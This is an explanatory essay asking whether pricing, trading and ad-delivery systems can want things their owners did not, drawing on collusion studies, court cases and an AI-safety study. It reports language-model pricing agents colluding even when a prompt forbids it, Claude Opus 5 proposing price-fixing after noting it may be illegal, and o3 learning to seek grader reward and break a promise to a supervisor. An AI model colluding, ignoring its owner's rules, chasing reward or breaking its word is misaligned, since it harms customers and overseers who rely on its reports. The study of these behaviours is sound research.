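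*Artificial Collusion*, in its 2026 journal version, finds that Q-learners collude in its experiments because both firms use the same algorithm, start it at the same time, and give it the same settings and prices to choose from. It concludes that such close coordination suggests the owners would need an explicit agreement. If they had one, the principal-attribution view would be plainly right, because the owners would want the high prices and would have chosen programs to produce them.

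Newer algorithms weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used programs that can charge any price in a range and learn a smooth rule instead of a table. They can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months at five minutes a period. In 36 per cent of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period undercut unprofitable. In the others, undercutting typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. Language models need no training in the market. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that they often charged more than the competitive price within 300 periods.

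Frick's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that high prices depend on a small table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners coordinated less as the number of available prices grew from 15 to 200, because the same amount of experimenting had to cover more situations. Frick's programs have no fixed grid of prices. But Frick's figure of 36 per cent is for price cuts lasting one period. Q-learners also deter those cuts, and were weak only against longer plans.

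### Two ways for trading programs to hold back

Slow learning matters less in financial markets, where millions of trades can happen in days or hours. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that each have some information about an asset's value and use reinforcement learning to decide how much to trade. A speculator with information that a share is underpriced will buy it, but its orders push the price up and reduce what everyone with the same information can earn. The speculators collude by all buying less, which earns each of them more, and one cheats by buying more than the others expect.

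Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs come to hold back. One is a strategy in which the programs monitor the market price and all trade aggressively for a while if it moves further than their usual orders would explain, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works only when other investors' trades don't move the price so much that they hide the cheating.

The other is a flaw in learning, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose that a large order gains 50 half the time and loses 30 half the time, so that it earns 10 on average, while a small order always earns 6. A program that looks only at immediate profit starts with the correct estimates. Then one large order loses 30. With a learning rate of 0.15, its new estimate is

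0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−30) = 4

If a trading program has bad luck with large orders, it rates small orders as better, and once it stops experimenting it will never place another large one. After good luck, it keeps placing large orders and soon corrects an estimate that is too high, so only bad luck has a lasting effect. When several programs share this bias toward small orders, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would in competition, even in markets too noisy for threats to work.

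Both kinds of program hold back and make unusually high profits, but an investigator could tell them apart by making one program place several very large orders. Programs that rely on threats would respond by trading aggressively, while programs with the learning flaw would carry on as before. Only the aggressive response would support saying that the programs hold back so that the others will too. The flawed programs have some disposition towards profit, but they hold back because they wrongly estimate that large orders are unprofitable.

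The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that trading models might learn that periods of market stress bring them more profit, and might then act to make such periods more likely. The committee presented this as a risk, not as something that models had already done.

Suppose a program holds a contract that pays 500 if a share price collapses. Selling a large block of shares costs it 50 and raises the chance of a collapse from 10 to 40 per cent. The higher chance is worth 150, so the expected gain after the cost is 100. If the program sells for that reason, it would stop selling if a collapse were already certain, so it intends the collapse under the test that Ward and colleagues propose. Another program might sell the same block during a fall because its reward penalises holding inventory. It would deepen the fall just as much,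 and a regulator could not tell the two programs apart from their orders, but the second program would still sell if the collapse were certain.

### German fuel stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German fuel stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). The stations have to report every price change, so the researchers had detailed price records, but no list of which stations used pricing software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers relied on brand-wide adoption, which individual stations don't control.

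*Learning to Charge More* reports that adopting pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This makes it less likely that the software had simply become better at judging what drivers would pay, because a station with no local rival should then have gained too. The software seems to have changed how stations competed.

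The records don't show how the software raised margins. Programs that punish undercutting would need all the stations to take part to raise margins, but so would programs that had become coupled, and so might simple rules that follow a rival's price. An earlier version of the study, from 2020, found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, which fits gradual learning by the programs. It also fits owners adjusting their settings as they found out what worked, in which case the learning, and perhaps the want for higher prices, would be the owners'.

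To decide among these explanations, someone would have to change a price and watch the response, or examine the software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market. Without this kind of evidence, an investigator can conclude that prices are above competitive levels but can't tell whether any program was trying to keep them there.

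### Programs that copy a rival's price

Prices can also rise when the programs don't learn. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Some could change prices hourly, others only daily or weekly. The faster retailers seemed to use rules that responded to the slower ones' prices. Brown and MacKay showed in a model that such rules raise prices above the usual competitive level even when each firm considers only its own profit and none collude.

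Suppose the first seller's owner in the two-seller market sets a price once a week, and the second seller's program copies it within seconds. If the first seller cuts its price from 8 to 7, the program matches the cut before customers notice a difference. Each seller then sells 80 units and earns 240, the same as before, whereas a successful undercut would have earned the first seller 330. If both are charging 6 and the first seller raises its price to 8, the program follows again, and each earns 240 instead of 200. The first owner therefore has a good reason to raise her price from 6 and none to cut it from 8. She needs no promise from the second owner, who may have chosen the copying rule only to avoid being undersold.

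When a rival cuts or raises its price, the copying program does the same. This is closer to what economists expect from a reward–punishment scheme than the behaviour of Q-learners that start a price war when a rival charges more. To call it collusion, Harrington also requires a mutual understanding among the firms that they are all using such a scheme. The copying program has no such understanding, but an investigator who only forced prices up and down between 6 and 8 might not notice. She would also have to raise the wholesale price, which a program that wanted profit would take into account and the copying program would ignore.

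## Can a system want something its owner does not?

A copying program can keep prices high even though its owner only wanted to avoid being undersold. Other systems depart further from what their owners asked for. An ad system may work as its designers planned and still pick an audience nobody wanted. A pricing agent may earn the profit its owner asked for in a way she never chose. Training may give a model a different aim from the one its designers intended. If a system's wants always belong to the people behind it, we should be able to trace each of these results to something one of those people wanted.

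### Job ads that reached more men than women

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) describes a Facebook ad for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. The ad was meant to reach both men and women, and Lambrecht and Tucker ran it in 191 countries, targeting everyone over 18. They bid up to 20 cents per click, and up to 60 cents in some countries, mostly richer ones, where the lower bid reached too few people. Over 20 per cent more men than women saw the ad, and the gap was especially wide among people in their prime career years.

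Lambrecht and Tucker first ruled out some obvious explanations. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so the system had not learned that women weren't interested. The platform had no shortage of women either. The gap was also unrelated to how many women in a country study or work, which counts against the idea that the system had picked up local prejudice.

They settled on price as the explanation. Advertisers pay more to reach women than men, particularly at the ages where the gap was widest, perhaps because women control much of household spending. Records from an online retailer supported this, since women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to buy something.

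Suppose the website bids 20 cents per click, and 1 per cent of men and 1.2 per cent of women who see the ad click on it. Showing the ad to a man is then worth 0.20 cents, and showing it to a woman 0.24 cents. If the best rival bids are 0.15 cents for the man and 0.30 cents for the woman, only the man sees the website's ad, although the woman is more likely to click.

Nobody in this auction wanted fewer women to learn about engineering. The website wanted women to see the ad, and the household brands that outbid it wanted customers. The bidding program didn't intend to keep women from seeing the ad either, according to the test for intent that Ward and colleagues propose. The program would still gain by bidding for men even if women were certain not to see the ad regardless of its bids, so keeping women away wasn't its reason for any bid.

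This is awkward for the principal-attribution view, because the wants that best explain the gap belong to other advertisers, who neither built nor used the website's bidding program and had probably never heard of the website.

### Who chose the audience

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and compared ads targeted at the same audience. When they changed only the budget, the share of men among those shown the ad fell from over 55 per cent at very low budgets to under 45 per cent at high ones. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, since an advertiser with little money loses the auctions for expensive viewers, though price is not the only cause of such gaps.

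The content of the ad made a much larger difference. An ad about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80 per cent male, and one about cosmetics an audience over 90 per cent female. To test whether viewers caused this by clicking on some ads and ignoring others, Ali and colleagues made the pictures more than 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while Facebook's software received the image. The ads still reached different audiences depending on the invisible picture. The software had apparently classified the picture and predicted who would be interested before anyone could react to it.

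The same thing happened with job ads. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for jobs at taxi companies. Ali and colleagues don't claim that these figures are typical of job ads.

Here the software comes closer to choosing an audience. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict who would see the ad for lumber jobs by assuming that the software wants clicks and believes men are more likely to click. Assuming that it also wants men to have the jobs wouldn't improve the prediction. The dispositional view leads to the same conclusion if the software would start showing the ad to women once it learned that they clicked more. The software intends to reach men to get clicks, but it doesn't intend to keep the ad from women.

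Anyone who holds the principal-attribution view has to explain whose want this choice of audience expresses, and there are at least three candidates. The advertiser wants good applicants at a low cost. The platform wants revenue and users who keep coming back, so a more relevant ad sometimes beats a higher bid in its auction. The viewer, whom the platform says it is serving with relevant ads, may want a better job, but a prediction about what women usually click on doesn't help a woman who would happily work in a sawmill.

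The platform has the best claim to be the system's owner, because it designed the prediction and runs the auction. The advertiser had little influence. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out their audience by running separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform automatically refused the ad because US law forbids aiming a job ad at only one sex. They doubt that reading the platform's code would have exposed the problem, since they would probably have found only a program that keeps advertisers' costs down.

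### The 2022 settlement with Meta

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of enabling discrimination in housing ads. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system contributed to discrimination. The Justice Department later took the case to federal court and settled it in June 2022 with Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads.

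Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen a running ad with everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race. The system then adjusts the ad's bids to bring the makeup of the two groups closer together. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference to 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of the covered housing ads by sex, and for 81 per cent by race. Meta also said it would extend the system to US ads for jobs and credit.

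Before the settlement, an ad's audience could drift towards men and nothing in the delivery system would respond. Now part of the system measures the drift and counteracts it, much as a thermostat responds to a cold room. So on Dennett's view and on the narrow dispositional view, the system wants a balanced audience at least in the sense that a thermostat wants a warm room.

The advertiser may not share that goal, and Meta adopted it under government pressure. In a 2025 audit, Basileal Imana and colleagues found that the system reduced the differences between audiences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so advertisers reached fewer people with the same budget. A defender of the principal-attribution view can trace the goal to the Justice Department, but the department neither owns the system nor uses it to advertise.

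The settlement was due to expire in June 2026. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group. The order weakens federal pressure in cases where nobody wanted the harm.

### Knight Capital's runaway orders

A system that isn't pursuing anything may also produce an outcome that nobody wanted. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, started using new trading software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order, the new software reused a switch that had activated a program for sending orders. Knight had stopped using that program in 2003 but had never deleted it. On the eighth server, the switch turned that program back on.

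The old program split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once those had filled the original order. But Knight had since moved the counter that triggered the stop, so the program kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Its staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program there as well.

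Someone who assumed that the program wanted profit would have expected it to stop as the losses grew. Someone who assumed it wanted only to fill a customer's order would have expected it to stop within moments. The program did have something like that second goal when its counter was connected, because it would have stopped once the customer had her shares, but without the counter it wasn't acting to reach any outcome.

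On all three views, therefore, neither Knight nor its program wanted the trades, and nobody wanted the skewed job ads, though Meta's delivery system was still pursuing clicks. To fix the problem, Knight needed to repair a fault, whereas Meta needed to add a goal to a system that was working properly.

### How a phrase in the prompt changes the price

An owner has less reason to complain when her agent makes money in a way she never considered. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) puts GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning programs. Each unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.47, and the price that would maximize the two sellers' combined profit is about 1.92.

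In every period, two copies of GPT-4, acting as rival sellers, each received instructions, their own cost, an upper limit for sensible prices, and a record of the last 100 periods. The record showed both sellers' prices but only the receiving copy's sales and profit. Because the model has no memory between periods, each copy also received the plans and insights it had written the period before. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new plans and insights, and set a price. The copies couldn't communicate, and neither was given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program.

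Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt. Both said that long-run profit was the top priority and asked the model to explore many strategies. The profitability prompt ended with a reminder not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt instead suggested some risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned price wars, retaliation or cooperation.

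The experiment consisted of 21 markets of 300 periods with each prompt. Over the last 50 periods, prices under the undercutting prompt averaged 1.69, well above the competitive level. Prices under the profitability prompt were higher, and some exceeded 1.92. When asked, output from the models with the profitability prompt also stated that a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, so the models did not lack that information.

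A careful owner might have asked in advance about collusion with other sellers. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it answered that it would not.

### Whether the written plans affect the price

The models' plans contain 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mention a price war. Of those 239, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 per cent of the 221 come from models with the profitability prompt. But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affected the models' behaviour.

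The researchers rewound each market to an early period, erased one model's insights, and replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. They then let the model set a price and compared it with the original price. Over 3,024 such trials, the average price was 0.039 higher, or about 9 per cent of the distance between the competitive price and the joint-profit price. In another 4,032 trials they inserted sentences that recommended undercutting, and the average price was 0.038 lower. Erasing the insights can't explain both results, because the researchers did this in both sets of trials and prices moved in opposite directions.

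The words in the plan therefore influence the price. But most of the price remains unexplained, because the effect is small and fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the original sentences mention a price war. Fish and colleagues suspect that the profitability prompt inclines models to avoid price wars even when they don't write about them. Consistent with this, the inserted warning raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but only by 0.020 under the profitability prompt.

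The threat of a price war that the models wrote about may have been mostly imaginary. Under the profitability prompt, when one model's price was 0.10 lower, the other's price in the next period was only about 0.01 lower on average. Under the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. These averages could hide a sharp response to a few deep cuts, but when Fish and colleagues matched a model given the profitability prompt with one given the undercutting prompt, the second charged less and earned more. On Stalnaker's formula, the first model can still want profit, since its high price would make sense if a price war were likely.

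### Other models, partners and ways of setting them up

The result extends beyond GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave the profitability prompt to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices averaged 1.79. Garra repeated the prompt comparison with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect in the same direction. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 per cent of markets with the profitability prompt and 29 per cent with the undercutting prompt.

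In earlier experiments, the two models in a market were usually identical, but real competitors may use different models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers using DeepSeek-R1. They made a model more or less patient by telling it how far into the future to count profits.

| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
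|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| Two models, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient models, one larger than the other | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

These results broadly follow the theory of tacit collusion, which requires both sellers to be patient. A patient model's price depends heavily on its partner even though its instructions stay the same, as one would expect if it wanted profit and treated a high price as a means to it. When the models differed in size, the larger one settled on a high price and the smaller one followed, an exception to the idea that differences between sellers undermine high prices.

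When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always better than later profit, prices stayed at about 1.69, and the models' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The models could still have been following this instruction, because even a very slight preference for early profit satisfies it. As in the earlier example with prices of 6 and 8, a seller needs only moderate patience to have a reason to keep its price high.

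In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gave the same prompt to the cheapest models from four companies and put them in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 72 per cent for Google's Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model.

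That conclusion may hold only for one way of connecting a model to a market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Models that saw the full record of prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a set of probabilities for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. An owner might pick the second arrangement because it needs fewer paid calls to the model, without realizing that it would affect competition.

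### Whose want a prompt creates

An owner can add a sentence to the prompt that raises the price without wanting high prices. An owner who writes "do not undermine profitability" and one who writes "a lower price sells more" may both want as much profit as possible. If so, their prices differ because of how the model responds to the wording, not because the owners want different things, and neither owner is likely to know in advance how the model will respond.

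On the dispositional view, the best candidate for having the want is the whole agent rather than the model alone. The agent includes the model, its prompt, its record of the market and its written plans. GPT-4 has no goal for shoe prices until someone tells it to set them, and it behaves differently under a different prompt. People's behavior also depends partly on what they are told. A sales manager may price more boldly after a pep talk, and we still say the boldness is hers. But she keeps the rest of her character when she changes jobs, while a pricing agent may lose its goal as soon as someone edits the prompt.

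The intentional stance leads to a similar answer for a different reason. Someone who knows both the model and the prompt can predict the agent's prices fairly well by assuming that it wants profit and worries about price wars. If the worry appears under one prompt but not another, she has to change the beliefs she attributes to the agent, but not the desire for profit.

A defender of the principal-attribution view can reply, as with the taxi passenger, that an owner who wants profit also wants whatever means produces it. This reply works when the means does produce profit, but it is less convincing when the agent charges more than the joint-profit price, or keeps its price high while a rival undercuts it and earns more. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices, and the sellers using Claude and DeepSeek took more of the gain by charging a few cents less. Once prices had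 settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Its owner might still prefer this to a price war, but her wish for profit doesn't explain why so much of the profit went to her competitors.

The owner can also forbid a means of making profit, such as collusion. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models ran firms and decided how much of each product to sell. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. An outside system that monitored the market and imposed penalties reduced severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to under 6 per cent. Garra likewise found that a warning reduced high prices but did not end them, whereas deducting expected damages from profits brought prices close to the competitive level. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, responded to an instruction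 to avoid collusion, so a ban can sometimes help.

An owner who wants profit and also forbids collusion has given her agent two wants, and she may not have said which comes first. If she sincerely put the ban first, her wants explain why the agent seeks profit, but not why it puts profit above the ban and colludes. Penalties worked better than bans, which suggests that these agents gave profit much more weight than the rule.

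Another example comes from a test of Claude Opus 5 by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated vending-machine businesses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products with its competitors anyway. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi. This fits wanting profit better than wanting high prices for their own sake, because the truces kept prices high, and an agent that wanted profit would break them whenever undercutting seemed to pay more.

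### Models that side with their grader

The agents in all these pricing experiments start with a goal that somebody gave them, but training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. OpenAI trained o3, a language model that reasons before it answers, partly by having an automated grader score its work and reinforcing whatever scored well. The developers wanted good work, but a model trained this way could instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards only good work, this model would behave identically to one that had learned to do good work.

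*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is seeking reward. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, changed what the model believed about the grader and watched whether its behaviour changed. They didn't rely on stating the new belief in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one attempt that did rely on the prompt, a model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that answer.

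They instead trained copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In another copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. If they had described only the grader's preference, a model that wanted to please its developers might have assumed that the developers shared it.

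The researchers set the beliefs, which removes much of the usual difficulty of separating goals from beliefs. If the first copy writes single quotation marks and the second writes double ones, the model is following the grader's preference.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please one party: graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then tested versions of o3 saved at four points in one training run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the shift towards the grader wasn't just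 a result of later versions absorbing documents better.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
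| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the rows grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Percentages can understate a change near 0 or 100, where there is little room left to move, so for coding style the researchers compared log-odds. If *p* is the rate, the log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, the difference in broken promises grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

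What its developers wanted would have been a very poor guide to the late version's behaviour. It usually broke its promise when the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and usually kept it when they said that leadership wanted the task finished. "It wants what the grader rewards" predicts both results, so it is clearly the better description under the intentional stance. It is also the better description under the dispositional view, at least for this kind of task, because the two descriptions differ in what the model would do under different beliefs. The trend was weaker in some other tasks, so the late version may have only part of the pattern of dispositions.

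The result also partly supports Butlin, who argues that a reinforcement learner's goal is to get more reward. But o3 did not fully side with the grader at first, so training on reward may produce this goal only gradually. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

OpenAI built the grader, so a defender of the principal-attribution view could argue that a model that obeys the grader is obeying OpenAI. But the developers used the grader to get good work, not to make its approval the model's purpose, so the model's goal of getting approval isn't derived from theirs. Searle's followers can still call that goal a metaphor, but they would be using the metaphor to predict what the model does, because the developers' real wants would lead them to predict the opposite.

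These findings come from a single training run and from versions of o3 that OpenAI had not yet given any safety training. Most of the tasks were short programming tasks. Training a model on invented documents may also have unintended effects on it. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more salient to the model.

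Researchers could use the same method on a pricing agent that a software company had trained by grading its results in simulated markets. One copy of the agent would read that the company's grader rewards high prices and that shop owners want low ones, and the other copy would read the reverse. If each copy charged the prices it had read the grader rewards, a shop owner could state clearly what she wanted and still get the opposite.

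## Whose state of mind courts look for

A shop owner who asked for low prices and got high ones may still have to defend them in court. What she wanted matters only if the law she is accused of breaking takes it into account. Price-fixing requires an agreement, the American offence of spoofing requires an intention to cancel an order, and a contract can fail because one side knew that the other was making a mistake. Courts have looked for this agreement, intention or knowledge in people, including in cases where a program placed every order. This is fairly easy when someone told the program what to do, and it becomes harder as people leave more decisions to the program.

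### Programs that carried out a plan

In 2013 David Topkins was a director at a Californian company that sold posters on Amazon. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), which charged him with price-fixing, describes how he and people at rival firms agreed to keep the prices of certain posters up. They then agreed to use specific pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes, and Topkins wrote code so that his company's software set prices according to the agreement. The software was an ordinary commercial product that collected rivals' prices and applied whatever rules the seller gave it.

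Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay $20,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), the government would have had to prove that a conspiracy existed, that he knowingly joined it, and that it affected trade between states. None of this depends on the software, and the sellers would have committed the same crime if they had changed every price by hand. They wanted high prices before the code existed, so the case fits the principal-attribution view, but it is not evidence about programs whose owners never made such a plan.

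Spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it, has been a crime in the United States since 2010. Prosecutors accused Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, of having that intention. He denied it, and much of the evidence against him came from the design of his programs.

*United States v. Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit upheld Coscia's conviction, describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts at 32,755, above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750. Other traders saw what looked like rising demand, and the five contracts sold at 32,755. Next the program did the same in reverse. It offered to buy five contracts at 32,750 and placed large orders to sell, totalling 184 contracts, at 32,770 and then 32,765. The price dropped, the small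 order filled, and the program cancelled the large ones. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over some ten weeks in 2011, Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. Park designed the large orders to avoid being filled, and they worked as designed. The programs cancelled them when a set time had passed (usually measured in milliseconds), when another trader filled part of a large order, or when the small order had filled completely.

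| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |

Cancelling orders isn't suspicious in itself, and Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of theirs. The law also allows orders that come with conditions, such as one that must be filled completely and at once or not at all. The court answered that a trader who places such an order intends it to be filled if its conditions are met, whereas Coscia intended from the start that his large orders would not be filled.

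He can't have formed a separate intention about each of 450,000 orders, nearly all of which lasted less than a second. The court inferred his intention from the instructions he had commissioned. It held that the three cancellation conditions, read together, "clearly indicate an intent to cancel", and that his trading record supported this.

The conditions prove more together than separately. An honest market maker might also withdraw an order after a few milliseconds because its price was out of date, or after a partial fill because she didn't want to hold any more. It is much harder to see why she would withdraw a large order to buy because a small order to sell had gone through, unless the large order was only meant to help the small one. Coscia didn't offer a good explanation. When investigators asked why only the large orders had these conditions, he said that was "just how it was programmed".

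The test for intent that Ward and colleagues propose gives the same result. Coscia would have had no reason to place large orders that at times put up to $50 million at risk if his small orders had been certain to fill at his chosen prices anyway. So he intended the market to move. His program followed fixed steps and would have placed the large orders regardless, so by the behavioural version of the test it intended nothing.

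If a firm rewards a learning program for trading profit, the program might discover the same trick. Its orders might match Coscia's exactly, but nobody would have asked for a decoy or written the cancellation conditions, so the design would no longer be evidence of what someone intended. A prosecutor would probably have to show that someone at the firm noticed what the program was doing and left it running. The same appeals court ruled again that spoofing is fraud in *United States v. Smith* in August 2025. But as Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* explains, the defendants were three former JPMorgan traders, so the court did not need to consider a trick that a program had learned on its own.

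### A sale at 250 times the market price

On 19 April 2017, a trading firm called B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin each. No person on either side knew about the sale until it was over. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal traced the price to a botched change of passwords.

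Quoine ran the exchange where the sale took place and, by its own estimate, made about 98 per cent of the market-making trades there. When it changed some passwords on 13 April, it forgot to update its market-making program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days, the number of open orders on the exchange fell. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2's program, meanwhile, had too few orders to calculate a price, so it used the one its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set for that situation, 10 bitcoin for one ether.

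Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms said that filled orders were irreversible. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about the terms and the other side knew. This defence was difficult to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they were made.

Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They considered his state of mind from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that the exchange was failing and had left his program running in order to profit, that knowledge would have counted against him.

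The judges found that Boonen had neither the knowledge nor the motive. He wanted the program to keep working when it had no prices to go on, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had already reduced the fallback price twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had not thought in any detail about how a trade at that price might come about. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the sale. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

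Lord Mance dissented. He thought the majority had left out what was going on in the market at the time, which is usually the most important evidence. Boonen could not have foreseen these particular trades, and he could always say that some trade at 10 bitcoin might one day be genuine. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 had more or less answered this itself when Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades, because nobody claimed that doing so would harm B2C2 or a third party.

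The majority relied on what a real person had believed months earlier, while Mance relied on an imaginary person with up-to-date beliefs. Neither attributed any knowledge to the programs, and the court did not need anyone at B2C2 to have wanted the sale. Boonen wanted his program to keep running, and B2C2 benefited from a contract he had considered unlikely. The judgment is therefore good evidence that a program's owner can gain or lose from what the program does, but weak evidence that the owner wanted it.

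The majority based its reasoning on deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. It said such a program does only what its programmer programmed it to do, so a court can work backwards from the output to the programmer's state of mind. The trial judge had expected the law to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Determinism may be the wrong place to draw this line. A large pricing network with its learning switched off is deterministic by that definition, but the engineers who trained it may not know what it will charge when a rival cuts its price. A simple repricer that chooses at random between undercutting by one cent and by two is not deterministic, yet its programmer knows both of the things it might do. The majority's method works when somebody chose the program's response to the situation. The court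 came closer to this condition when it added that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to varying conditions. Working backwards from a learned policy leads to a person who chose a reward and training data, but who may have had no beliefs about the response in question. Mance's test would still work there, because it doesn't depend on what the programmer was thinking.

### What counts as an agreement

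In competition cases, courts look at the relationship between firms. Under the Sherman Act, the main American statute, rivals are liable for fixing prices only if they formed a contract, combination or conspiracy. It need not be written or even spoken. The Supreme Court has described it as a meeting of minds, which juries can infer from how the firms behaved.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement. Parallel conduct, such as charging similar prices, is not enough if independent decisions would explain it just as well. Lawyers call the additional facts "plus factors". Examples include a meeting shortly before a price rise, or a price rise that would have lost money for any firm that tried it alone. European law goes somewhat further because it also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly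 cooperate without reaching a full agreement. But it lets each firm adapt to what it sees its rivals doing.

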